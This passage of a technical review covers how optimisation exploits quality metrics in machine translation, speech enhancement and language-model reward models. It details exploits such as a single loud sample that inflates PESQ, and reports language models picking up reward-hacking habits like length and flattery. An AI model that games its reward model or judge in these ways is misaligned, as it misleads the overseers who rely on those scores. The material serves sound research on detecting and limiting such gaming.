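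The repair also introduced a new flaw, because a translation that copies words from the source gets a high matching score. Training could therefore produce sentences that mix two languages, and the language detector often missed them. Liu and colleagues added a second detector that finds the foreign segments and hides them before the word matching.

They chose the weight of 20 by trying six values. As the weight rose from 0 to 20, spBLEU on the validation set improved from 12.88 to 19.71, while MetricX and xCOMET became slightly worse. They trusted spBLEU over the other two metrics, partly because training on a learned metric may have inflated those scores. At a weight of 25, all three scores got worse.

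Over 1,414 language directions, the repaired reward raised LLaMAX's average spBLEU from 17.27 to 19.49. The translations' average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, a language model not used in the training, rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100. People also compared the trained model with the original in two directions. They preferred the trained model in 42% of cases from Azerbaijani to Portuguese, with 34% ties, and in 51% from English to Kannada, with 39% ties. These are clear improvements, although the human comparison covered only two of the 1,414 directions.

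Each of these repairs targets a failure that the researchers had already seen, and MetricX itself stays frozen. (A method called RIVAL retrains the metric during training instead.)

### Choosing among finished translations

Selection by a metric can't turn a model into a producer of hotel reviews, since the model's weights never change. Minimum Bayes risk decoding selects with a metric that needs a reference, and lets the candidates serve as references for one another. From a set $C$ of candidates it picks

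$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y\in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y'\in C}u(y,y'),$$

where $u(y,y')$ is the metric's score for $y$ when $y'$ is the reference. The idea is that good translations resemble one another, whereas mistakes tend to differ. It takes a lot of computation, because 100 candidates require 9,900 comparisons even without comparing any candidate to itself. Minimum risk training pays its cost once, as Yan and colleagues point out, while this method pays it for every sentence.

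If the metric has a blind spot, the winner may contain exactly the kind of error that the metric ignores. Imagine three translations of a sentence about a meeting at 15:00. A and B give the right time in rather different words. C gives 13:00, but its plain wording is close to both of the others. Suppose the metric barely notices the time and gives the pair A and B a score of 0.80, A and C 0.90, and B and C 0.84. Leaving out comparisons of a candidate with itself, the averages are

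$$A:\tfrac{0.80+0.90}{2}=0.85,\qquad B:\tfrac{0.80+0.84}{2}=0.82,\qquad C:\tfrac{0.90+0.84}{2}=0.87.$$

C wins even though it has the wrong time. If the metric deducted 0.2 for each mismatch, A would win with 0.75, ahead of B at 0.72 and C at 0.67.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used COMET to choose among sampled translations between English and German and examined its choices. They found that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. Training it on additional artificial examples of these errors did not fully fix the problem. Their method is useful as a middle ground between an attack study and a training experiment, because an ordinary translation model produces all the candidates and the search needs no further training.

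Most selection errors are subtler than a wrong time, and selecting with a metric can still improve translations on average. The size of the improvement is hard to measure. An engineer who selects with COMET can't also use COMET to evaluate the result, so the usual practice is to evaluate with another metric. The Google paper *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared metric scores with human ratings and found that neural metrics overrated translations selected with the same metric or with a different neural metric. Selecting with a combination of metrics reduced the problem, and human raters preferred the results to those from a single metric.

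In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference. It occurs whenever engineers use the same metric, or related ones, to build and evaluate a system. They found it both when engineers select translations with a metric and when they filter training data with one. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the study, selecting with a metric can severely distort the scores of individual translations and reduce their agreement with human judgments.

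### Why a related metric is a weak check

Many metrics share blind spots partly because they start from the same pretrained network. COMET and UniTE use XLM-RoBERTa, while BERTScore and BLEURT use BERT or close relatives. If the shared network turns "15:00" and "13:00" into almost the same features, metrics built on it will have trouble telling apart sentences that differ only in those times. Fine-tuning can in principle separate the features, but learned quality metrics mostly train on the same WMT ratings, so they tend to miss the same errors even after fine-tuning.

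During Yan and colleagues' training runs for translation into English, COMET and UniTE were especially strongly correlated, as were BLEURT and BERTScore. When they optimised COMET for English-to-German translation, UniTE rose by about 10% while BLEU fell by 15%. The rise in UniTE is poor evidence that the translations improved, because a flaw shared by UniTE and COMET could also have caused it.

A metric can reveal another metric's failure even when the two are built on related networks. When optimising for BLEURT produced the hotel reviews, BERTScore fell below zero because it compares sentences word by word, and the reviews shared few words with the references. BLEURT reduces the whole pair of sentences to one summary, which more easily loses information about individual words. Metrics built on different networks can still miss the same failure. MetricX is built on mT5, a different multilingual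 network from xCOMET's, yet xCOMET failed to penalise the overlong translations that training on MetricX had encouraged.

Most metrics split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary before passing it to the network, and this step can also discard characters. The title of a paper in the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page says that translation metrics "cannot judge what their tokeniser deletes". Two metrics that share a vocabulary would lose the same characters.

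A better check therefore has to work differently from the target metric, even if it is less accurate. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, spBLEU revealed the overlong translations. Similarly, squared error and SSIM detected edits aimed at newer image metrics in the attacks by Siniukov and colleagues. But BLEU also has flaws, so people have to look at the translations when it disagrees with a learned metric.

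### Rankings by metrics and by people

WMT's annual contest gives the most public comparison of automatic and human rankings. In 2024, Unbabel-Tower70B, a language model that the translation company Unbabel had adapted for the contest, led the automatic ranking but not the human one (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Unbabel had used several quality signals to select the system's final translations, so a natural explanation is that this step inflated its automatic score. The contest can't confirm this because Unbabel's entry also differed from its rivals in size and training data. Only a comparison with the same system without the selection step would show how much the step inflated the score.

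Kocmi and colleagues warned that their preliminary automatic ranking of 2025 might be biased towards such entries. WMT (2026) later announced that it would not release preliminary automatic results in 2026. People would evaluate every entry except obviously broken ones, whereas earlier contests had used automatic scores to drop weak systems before the human evaluation. This change gives a fairer chance to systems that score badly on a metric but that people rate highly.

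Metrics still influence the contest less visibly, through the reference translations. Many language pairs in 2026 had no human references, and *In the Blind* (2026) describes how a research team built substitutes by using MetricX to choose among the outputs of several translation systems. The team picked MetricX because it was the only one of three candidate metrics that followed the human ranking of systems from 2025. xCOMET served only to break near-ties. The chosen translations scored about as well on MetricX as those that people had rated best in 2025, but the metrics are worst at telling translations apart in that range. A system trained on MetricX might also end up closer to these references than an equally good system trained without it, and so gain an advantage under any metric that uses them.

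The metrics also appear to have become less accurate. WMT runs a separate contest for metrics, which compares their scores with human judgments. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its translation models, reproduces some of the 2026 results. The first column below shows how well differences between a metric's scores for individual translations match differences between human scores, and the second shows how well the metric compares whole systems.

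| Metric | Individual translations | Whole systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| Llama 3.3 judge | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| COMETKiwi (2022 version) | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

The formula chrF counts the short character sequences that a translation shares with the reference. It is much cruder than COMET but compared whole systems more accurately. COMET was very slightly more accurate on individual translations. COMETKiwi, the quality estimation version of COMET, did worst in both comparisons.

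Interference could produce this pattern, since optimising a system for COMET or a related metric would raise all of its scores, distorting comparisons between systems more than those within one. Another possible cause is that systems in the 2026 contest had to follow instructions about style and terminology, which the older metrics were never trained to assess. Older metrics may also be poor at distinguishing between newer, better systems, as Sellam and colleagues feared. How much each cause contributed is unclear without a breakdown of the results by how each system used metrics.

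### Language models as the new metrics

Many engineers have responded by asking a general language model to evaluate translations. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, uses a GPT-5.6 judge on the grounds that xCOMET and MetricX no longer agree well with human evaluation, and cites WMT's 2025 metrics contest. The contest's results were more mixed. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reported that large language models did well at ranking systems, but reference-based metrics were better at rating individual segments. By 2026 the best language models led at both tasks, although a judge based on the older Llama 3.3 still averaged less than chrF in the table.

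Engineers also use these judges to select translations. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) generated several successive drafts of each translation, had language models compare every pair of drafts, and selected the draft with the most votes. Eight drafts would need 28 comparisons. On the 2025 test data, this method worked clearly better than scoring each draft separately and keeping the one with the highest score.

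The risk of interference also applies when language models act as judges, and *Hy-MT3* gives a possible example. Tencent rated translation models with TransRubric, which averaged the verdicts of two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself had the highest average of all the systems tested, at 94.09 when allowed to reason before answering. A second method, which used a judge from OpenAI, ranked the same system fourth, at 82.68, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash may have given higher scores to its own style of translation. But the top four were within 0.6 points of one another under the second method, and the two methods also use different instructions, so the change in rank is only suggestive.

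These judges are more consistent than people, which makes them convenient but possibly easier to exploit, because an optimiser can take advantage of a consistent bias more easily than random error. When *Hy-MT3* compared ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English, their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100. For ten repeated runs of TransRubric, the figure was only 3.3. The comparison is not quite fair, because the annotators were ten different people, while the ten runs used the same models. TransRubric agreed with experts about which of two translations was better in just 59.9% of cases, against an average of 54.7% for the annotators.

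## Listening tests of speech systems trained on a quality score

When a translation metric overrates a bad sentence, the mistake lies somewhere in a large network and is hard to trace. Speech enhancement, which removes background noise from recordings, is easier to study. Its standard quality score, PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), is a hand-written formula, so researchers can find the step that goes wrong. PESQ has no usable gradient, so engineers usually train the generator on a differentiable surrogate of it. Let $H$ be the rating that listeners give a recording, $P$ its PESQ score and $S$ the surrogate's score, all on the same scale. Then

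$$S-H=(S-P)+(P-H).$$

The first bracket is the surrogate's error, which researchers can measure by running the original PESQ program. The second is PESQ's own error, which they can measure with listening tests.

### PESQ and its two surrogates

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) published PESQ in 2001 for testing telephone networks. The program takes a clean recording and a degraded copy, matches their timing and loudness, and converts both into a representation modelled on human hearing. It then adds up the differences and maps the total to a predicted listener rating, from 1 to about 4.6. The ITU withdrew PESQ in 2018 in favour of a successor called POLQA (Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets, *Navigating PESQ*, 2025), but researchers kept using PESQ. A Google Scholar search for PESQ returned more than 4,600 results for 2024, compared with just over 100 for POLQA.

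One kind of surrogate is a rewritten version of the formula. AudioLabs' *torch pesq* leaves out the time alignment and simplifies the loudness matching so that gradients can pass through. On the recordings that Torcoli and colleagues tested, its root-mean-square error against the ITU's program was 0.14 points, though its scores for a few recordings were much further off. AudioLabs warns that this loss works badly on its own and recommends combining it with SI-SDR, the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio. SI-SDR compares the energy of the part of the output that matches the clean speech with the energy of everything else. At 0 decibels the two are equal, and each additional 10 decibels multiplies the ratio by ten.

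The other kind of surrogate is a network that learns to predict PESQ from examples. Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019), in *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, trained such a network, froze it, and trained a generator to raise its predictions. True PESQ improved quickly at first, but with further training it began to fall while the predicted score kept rising, because the frozen network had never trained on outputs like those the generator was now producing.

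Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *MetricGAN*, responded by retraining the predictor along with the generator, as in a GAN. Let $x$ be the noisy recording, $y$ the clean one, $G(x)$ the enhanced one, and $Q$ the PESQ score rescaled so that 1 is perfect. The discriminator $D$ minimises

$$L_D=\mathbb{E}\left[(D(y,y)-1)^2+(D(G(x),y)-Q(G(x),y))^2\right],$$

and the generator minimises

$$L_G=\mathbb{E}\left[(D(G(x),y)-1)^2\right].$$

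An ordinary discriminator learns to output 0 for anything the generator produces, whereas MetricGAN's learns to output the enhanced recording's rescaled PESQ. If that score is 0.6 and the discriminator predicts 0.8, training the discriminator lowers the prediction towards 0.6, while training the generator changes the recording in ways that raise the prediction towards 1. The predictions are reliable only for recordings similar to those the discriminator has recently trained on, so training alternates between the two networks.

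This retraining can shrink the first bracket, $S-P$, but not the second. The discriminator's labels are PESQ scores, so even a perfect MetricGAN discriminator would reproduce every error in PESQ.

### The PESQetarian

To find out how bad these blind spots are, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained the same network of about 30 million weights with different losses. One version minimised squared error, and another, called the PESQetarian, maximised PESQ through torch-pesq. The recordings came from VoiceBank-DEMAND, a standard collection of read English sentences mixed with noise.

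| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy original | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 dB | 8.3% |
| Squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 dB | 7.6% |
| PESQetarian | 3.82 | 1.46 | -19.8 dB | 8.5% |

The word error rate comes from a speech recogniser, which still transcribed the PESQetarian's output about as accurately as the noisy originals. But at -19.8 decibels, the rest of the output had about 95 times the energy of the clean speech, and much of it was a high-pitched artefact.

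Ten audio experts rated ten test recordings in each version from 0 to 100. They rated the PESQetarian lowest, below the untreated noisy recordings, and rated the squared-error model much higher. The effect is large enough for a small panel to show. Scores from POLQA, which wasn't used in training, also showed the failure, although POLQA could score only a little over half of the files because many were too short.

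The researchers also trained a version to maximise PESQ while making SI-SDR as low as possible, in order to find distortions that PESQ doesn't penalise. This version added a click at the start of each recording that was so loud that the speech after it was inaudible.

### How one click raises the score

The click raises PESQ even without any enhancement. De Oliveira and colleagues replaced the first sample of each noisy test recording with the number 666 and changed nothing else. Average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, a score that would have placed fourth on the public leaderboard for this dataset in June 2024.

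The trick exploits two steps of the formula. To match loudness, PESQ estimates each recording's power from the sum of its squared samples, and one huge sample can dominate that sum. Suppose a four-second recording has 64,000 samples, normally between -1 and 1, with an average square of 0.01, so the squares add up to 640. A first sample of 666 adds $666^2=443{,}556$, making the total about 694 times too large. Ignoring PESQ's filters, matching the power would then make the recording about $\sqrt{694}\approx26$ times too quiet. When the level is this far off, PESQ severely underestimates the differences between the noisy recording and the clean one.

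The click itself ought to count as an enormous difference. But PESQ next cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and multiplies each by a Hann window, a curve that starts at zero, rises and returns to zero. The first sample of the first frame is therefore multiplied by exactly zero. The click distorts the loudness estimate and then vanishes before PESQ compares the recordings. (The ITU's guidance recommends half a second of silence at each end of a recording, which the trick ignores.)

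The researchers repaired torch-pesq by replacing the sum of squares with the 85th percentile of the squared samples, multiplied by the number of samples. A single outlier among 64,000 samples hardly changes that percentile. The repaired version lost little accuracy and still had a correlation of 0.973 with real PESQ on the test set.

The repair fixed only the loudness estimate, however. The PESQetarian's high-pitched artefacts didn't depend on a click, so a system can still use them to exploit PESQ. The added checks on MetricX had the same limitation, because each one blocked a failure that somebody had already noticed. PESQ is at least short enough for an engineer to read through, unlike a network with millions of weights.

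### Surrogate error and metric error

The PESQetarian's true PESQ of 3.82 suggests that it was exploiting PESQ itself, not only torch-pesq's imperfect copy of it. Another experiment by de Oliveira and colleagues allows a rough measurement of this. Without a generator, they directly adjusted the individual audio samples of six noisy recordings for 25,000 steps to improve the torch-pesq score. They kept the first and last few hundred samples fixed to rule out the click.

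| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| torch-pesq | 1.89 | 4.40 |
| PESQ | 1.91 | 3.76 |
| POLQA | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| SI-SDR | 8.5 dB | 0.5 dB |

The surrogate's score rose by 2.51 points and true PESQ by 1.85. The difference of 0.66 points, about a quarter of the surrogate's gain, came from exploiting differences between torch-pesq and PESQ. For some recordings, true PESQ fell late in the process while the surrogate's score kept improving, as also happened with the frozen network of Fu, Liao and Tsao.

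The other 1.85 points were a real rise in PESQ, but there is little sign that the recordings sounded better. POLQA fell by 0.73 points, and the researchers heard distortion and stronger noise than in the originals. If quality did not improve at all, PESQ's own error accounts for nearly three times as much of the false gain as the surrogate's error, so a perfect copy of PESQ would have removed only the smaller part of that gain. This estimate rests on six recordings and informal listening. It also comes from editing samples directly, which is closer to an attack study than to training, so the proportions could differ for a trained generator.

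### PESQ as one term in the loss

Engineers normally add PESQ to a loss that keeps the output close to the clean recording, rather than training on PESQ alone. *Investigating training objective for flow matching-based speech enhancement* (2025) adds both torch-pesq and SI-SDR terms, even though it warns that optimising PESQ directly can produce unnatural distortions.

Richter, de Oliveira and Gerkmann (2024), in *Investigating Training Objectives for Generative Speech Enhancement*, trained a diffusion model with the loss

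$$\lVert \hat X-X\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert\hat x-x\rVert_1-\alpha_P\,\mathrm{PESQ}(\hat x,x).$$

$X$ and $x$ are the clean recording's spectrogram and waveform, and the hats mark the model's estimates. The weight $\alpha_P$ sets the influence of PESQ, computed with torch-pesq. The researchers concluded from automatic scores that the PESQ term improved perceptual quality.

Two years later, some of the same researchers ran a listening test, reported in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026). Twelve audio experts listened to pairs of enhanced recordings in a soundproof booth and chose the one that sounded better. Each made 48 comparisons, not counting screening questions. Half of the recordings came from VoiceBank-DEMAND, which the models had been trained on, and half from EARS-WHAM, a harder collection they had not been trained on.

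| Weight of PESQ | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR | PESQ on unfamiliar recordings | Bradley-Terry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.91 | 4.32 | 19.4 dB | 1.85 | 0.534 |
| 0.0005 | 3.56 | 4.40 | 13.2 dB | 2.26 | 0.371 |
| 0.001 | 3.73 | 4.22 | 7.7 dB | 2.32 | 0.095 |

The shares in the last column come from fitting the Bradley-Terry model, which reward models also use, to the experts' choices. A speech model's estimated chance of beating another is its share divided by the sum of their two shares. The model without PESQ would beat the middle one in $0.534/(0.534+0.371)\approx59\%$ of comparisons and the one with the most PESQ in about 85%.

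The higher weight clearly did harm. It raised PESQ by 0.82 points but lowered SI-SDR by 11.7 decibels, which means unwanted energy grew about fifteenfold relative to the speech. The evidence against the smaller weight is weaker. On familiar recordings, the experts liked that model about as much as the one without PESQ, and they preferred the one without PESQ mainly on unfamiliar recordings.

POLQA was a poor held-out metric here. It detected the PESQetarian's gross failure, but it scored the middle model highest on both datasets, while the experts preferred the model trained without PESQ. POLQA works much like PESQ, so the two probably miss some of the same flaws.

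Other common checks are even less independent. Many papers report CSIG, CBAK and COVL, three formulas meant to predict ratings of the speech, the background and the overall quality. All three include PESQ, which accounted for 59%, 69% and 91% of their variance in the 2026 data. The MetricGAN paper reported that training on PESQ also improved these three metrics, which is weak evidence of a broader improvement because of this overlap.

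### A surrogate that failed on new recordings

The 2026 experiment also covered SEMamba, a different enhancement network, trained with and without a MetricGAN-style loss meant to raise PESQ. The loss raised PESQ slightly on familiar recordings, from 3.35 to 3.42, but lowered it on unfamiliar ones, from 2.21 to 2.16.

The discriminator's predictions help explain this. For the model trained with the metric loss, the discriminator predicted an average PESQ of 3.34 on familiar recordings, where the true value was 3.42, and 1.75 on unfamiliar ones, where the true value was 2.16. De Oliveira and colleagues think the discriminator generalised badly because it had trained only on VoiceBank-DEMAND, which is small and covers a narrow range of noise levels. The generator presumably learned changes that raise PESQ only on recordings of that kind.

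Torch-pesq has no training data to overfit, and the diffusion models trained on it kept most of their PESQ advantage on unfamiliar recordings. Their problem was mainly PESQ's own error (the second bracket). SEMamba's metric loss had the surrogate's error as well. The experts preferred SEMamba without the metric loss. If they had no real preference, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 3% of the time. This is fairly modest evidence from one panel, but it agrees with the diffusion results.

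### Training on predicted ratings

Training on a network that predicts human ratings directly, instead of on PESQ, does not guarantee that listeners will prefer the result. DNSMOS, a widely used network of this kind, needs no clean reference. In the CHiME-7 speech enhancement contest, a University of Sheffield team used the MetricGAN method to optimise for DNSMOS. *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task* (2024) reports that the team's system had the best overall DNSMOS score, 3.56, compared with 3.07 for the eventual winner. But the 32 listeners rated it worst of the four systems they heard, and worse than the unprocessed recordings. Pure white noise scored 2.22 on DNSMOS, not far below the 2.85 for simulated noisy speech.

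PESQ, computed on simulated recordings that had a clean reference, ranked the four systems in line with the listeners. This suggests that an old formula like PESQ can still be a useful check on a system trained for a different score.

In *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks* (2024), Close, Hain and Goetze of the Sheffield team then investigated what had gone wrong. They built a new rating predictor, froze it, and varied its weight in the loss. The rest of the loss compared the output's spectrogram with that of the clean speech. Sixteen people rated the results from 1 to 5.

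| Weight of predictor | Predictor's score | PESQ | Listeners' overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy original | 0.58 | 1.97 | 3.67 |
| 0 | 0.65 | 2.99 | 4.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 2.93 | 4.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 2.65 | 3.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 2.37 | 3.94 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.43 | – |

As the predictor's weight increased, a speech-like sound that was in neither the noisy nor the clean recording became more prominent in the first half second. With the predictor as the only loss, the rest of the output was meaningless noise, but the output scored 0.88, well above the 0.67 for clean speech. In the one-number GAN example, too, the only warning sign was an output that scored higher than real data. The ratings don't fall steadily as the weight increases, but with only three recordings per system, the reversal between 0.5 and 0.9 may be due more to which recordings were selected than to the training.

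### Larger panels and favourable results

Most of these panels had between 10 and 16 people, often experts with good headphones, and ordinary listeners may care about different things. PESQ matched listeners' judgments only weakly in a larger test, *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (Jepsen and Jensen, 2026), in which 92 volunteers compared recordings from four recent systems online. The difference in PESQ between two versions of a recording had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with which one people preferred, and 0.05 with how reliably they could tell the two apart. For SCOREQ, a network trained on human ratings, the figures were 0.75 and 0.59. The test did not vary the training loss, so it is evidence about PESQ's accuracy but not about the harm done by optimising it.

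Torcoli and colleagues report that PESQ's correlation with listeners' scores was at least 0.73 in two listening tests of speech enhancement, but 0.28 in a third, which included a generator optimised for PESQ. They attribute the drop to overfitting, though the tests also differed in other ways.

Listeners have also preferred systems trained on a perceptual score in some tests. In a test by Fu, Liao and Tsao, 15 people compared 20 pairs of recordings and significantly preferred the generator fine-tuned on the frozen PESQ predictor to one trained on squared error. In another test, 15 listeners preferred MetricGAN to both a generator trained on absolute error and a conventional GAN. Both panels were slightly larger than the panels of 10 and 12 experts who found harm from training on PESQ, so their size is no reason to dismiss the results.

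The difference probably comes from how far the optimisation went and what the generator could do. Both 2019 systems raised PESQ by only about 0.1 points over their baselines in these tests. Their generators also worked by multiplying each part of the noisy spectrogram by a number between 0 and 1, so they could turn sounds down but couldn't add a whistle or a huge click. The PESQetarian and the diffusion models generated the whole spectrogram and had no such restriction.

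Researchers can also train a useful loss directly on human judgments, without PESQ. In *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences*, Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) collected about 55,000 judgments of whether two short recordings were identical, concentrating on differences that people could only just hear. Their metric compares weighted network features, much as LPIPS does. When they used it to train a noise-removal network, listeners preferred the results to those of every baseline.

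Training with a discriminator can also raise listeners' ratings. In a listening test in *Leveraging Discriminative Latent Representations for Conditioning GAN-Based Speech Enhancement* (2025), a GAN-trained model averaged 68 out of 100, while its conventional, non-generative version averaged 49. The two had similar PESQ scores, so comparing them on PESQ would have largely missed how much better listeners rated the GAN-trained model.

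## Comparison with reward-model hacking in language models

Listening panels of a dozen people can compare finished systems, but they can't track quality through thousands of training updates. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this problem by replacing human judges with a second network. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, remains the standard account of what happens when a language model is trained against a frozen reward model.

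### A network in place of people

Researchers treated the scores of a reward model with six billion weights, called the gold model, as the truth. They had a language model write 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions and used the gold model to pick the better answer in each pair. They used 90% of these choices to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and also scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose for a while and then fell.

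To compare runs, they measured how far optimisation had moved the policy from its starting point. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is 0 when the policy gives every answer the same probability as before. In best-of-$n$ selection, where the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, it equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

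$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

$R$ is the gain over the original policy, $\alpha$ sets the early gains, and $\beta$ sets how quickly they wear off.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ in the best-of-$n$ formula. The gain is then $d-0.1d^2$. Its slope, $1-0.2d$, is zero at $d=5$, where the gain peaks at $5-2.5=2.5$. At $d=10$ the gain is $10-10=0$, so the answers are no better than before optimisation, and beyond that they are worse. In practice, a distance of 5 would take about 200 billion candidates per prompt. The largest experiment used 60,000, a distance of about 3.2, so any real curve that turned down did so much earlier than in this example. The researchers had chosen the formula from data with at most 1,000 candidates, so its good fit at 60,000 was a successful prediction.

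The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, it peaks at $d=e\approx2.7$ with a gain of about 1.4, and returns to zero at $d=e^2\approx7.4$. Reinforcement learning also moves the policy much further for the same gain, so the same distance doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score instead of distance.

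Gao and colleagues discuss four ways for a proxy to mislead, and explain the curve mainly by two of them. One is random error. If quality has a variance of 3 and the proxy's error a variance of 1, an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only $4\times\tfrac{3}{3+1}=3$ points better. Under fairly mild assumptions this slows the rise in quality but never reverses it. The fall probably comes from the other cause, which is that the proxy fails on answers unlike those it trained on. Longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, for example, and the proxy then keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. (The remaining two are features that accompany quality without causing it, which should act much like random error, and active manipulation of the proxy by the policy, for which the researchers considered their models too weak.)

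Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the damage, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from its original version, a very common remedy, only made the policy stop earlier along the same curve in this setting. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original.

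No person rated any of these optimised answers. If the gold model and the proxy share an error, the gold score can rise where people would see no improvement, so curves based on human ratings could well be worse.

### What later experiments changed

The falling curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that fine-tune a language model directly on preferences. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fit these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, and had half the error of a simple quadratic.

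Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The largest possible gain is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

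where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While $K$ is the smaller term, more optimisation can help. Once the logarithm is smaller, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and moving the policy further only risks harm.

Experiments tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of up to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold score, against 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth is clearly slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted finished answers and did not train a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested under reinforcement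 learning.

Collecting comparisons on the policy's latest answers may work better than collecting more of the old kind. Gao and colleagues estimated the effect by splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. If every round follows the same curve and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k .$$

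With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a single round of length 7.4 ends with no gain, while four rounds covering the same distance would end with a gain of about 5.1, far more than the single-round peak of 1.4. These figures come from a calculation with generous assumptions, not from a measurement.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran the experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each of four rounds, the policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed above that level throughout. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and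 some over-optimisation remained.

The best results came from training each proxy on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from its original version. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. The formula fits the restarting method poorly, because adding up distances assumes that each policy continues from the last.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had less success with a single round of repairs. They trained a language model to reply to patients in counselling conversations, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward rose throughout training, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark, graded by another language model, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. They listed the bad habits the model had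 picked up and added about 15,000 comparisons that penalised those habits to the original 30,000. Training against the new reward model produced the same rise and fall in the benchmark score, with mostly different bad habits.

But no person judged the new pairs. The preferred reply only had to avoid the listed habits and score well under the old reward model, so any mistakes not on the list stayed in the labels. Their own method leaves the reward model unchanged. Every five updates, a language model searches recent replies for suspicious habits and writes penalties for them. With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80.

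### The judges side by side

| | Discriminator | Perceptual distance or quality metric | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Real examples and the generator's own outputs | Human choices or ratings, usually of older systems' outputs | Human choices, often between answers from an early version of the policy |
| Training on new outputs | Continuous | Rare | Sometimes, in rounds |
| What the generator receives | Gradient, for images and sound | Gradient for images and sound, usually scores for text | Usually scores; sometimes a gradient for images |
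| Typical damage | Missing kinds of output | Ringing, whistles, universal translations | Length, flattery, stock phrases |
| Visible in a single output? | Often not | Often | Often not |

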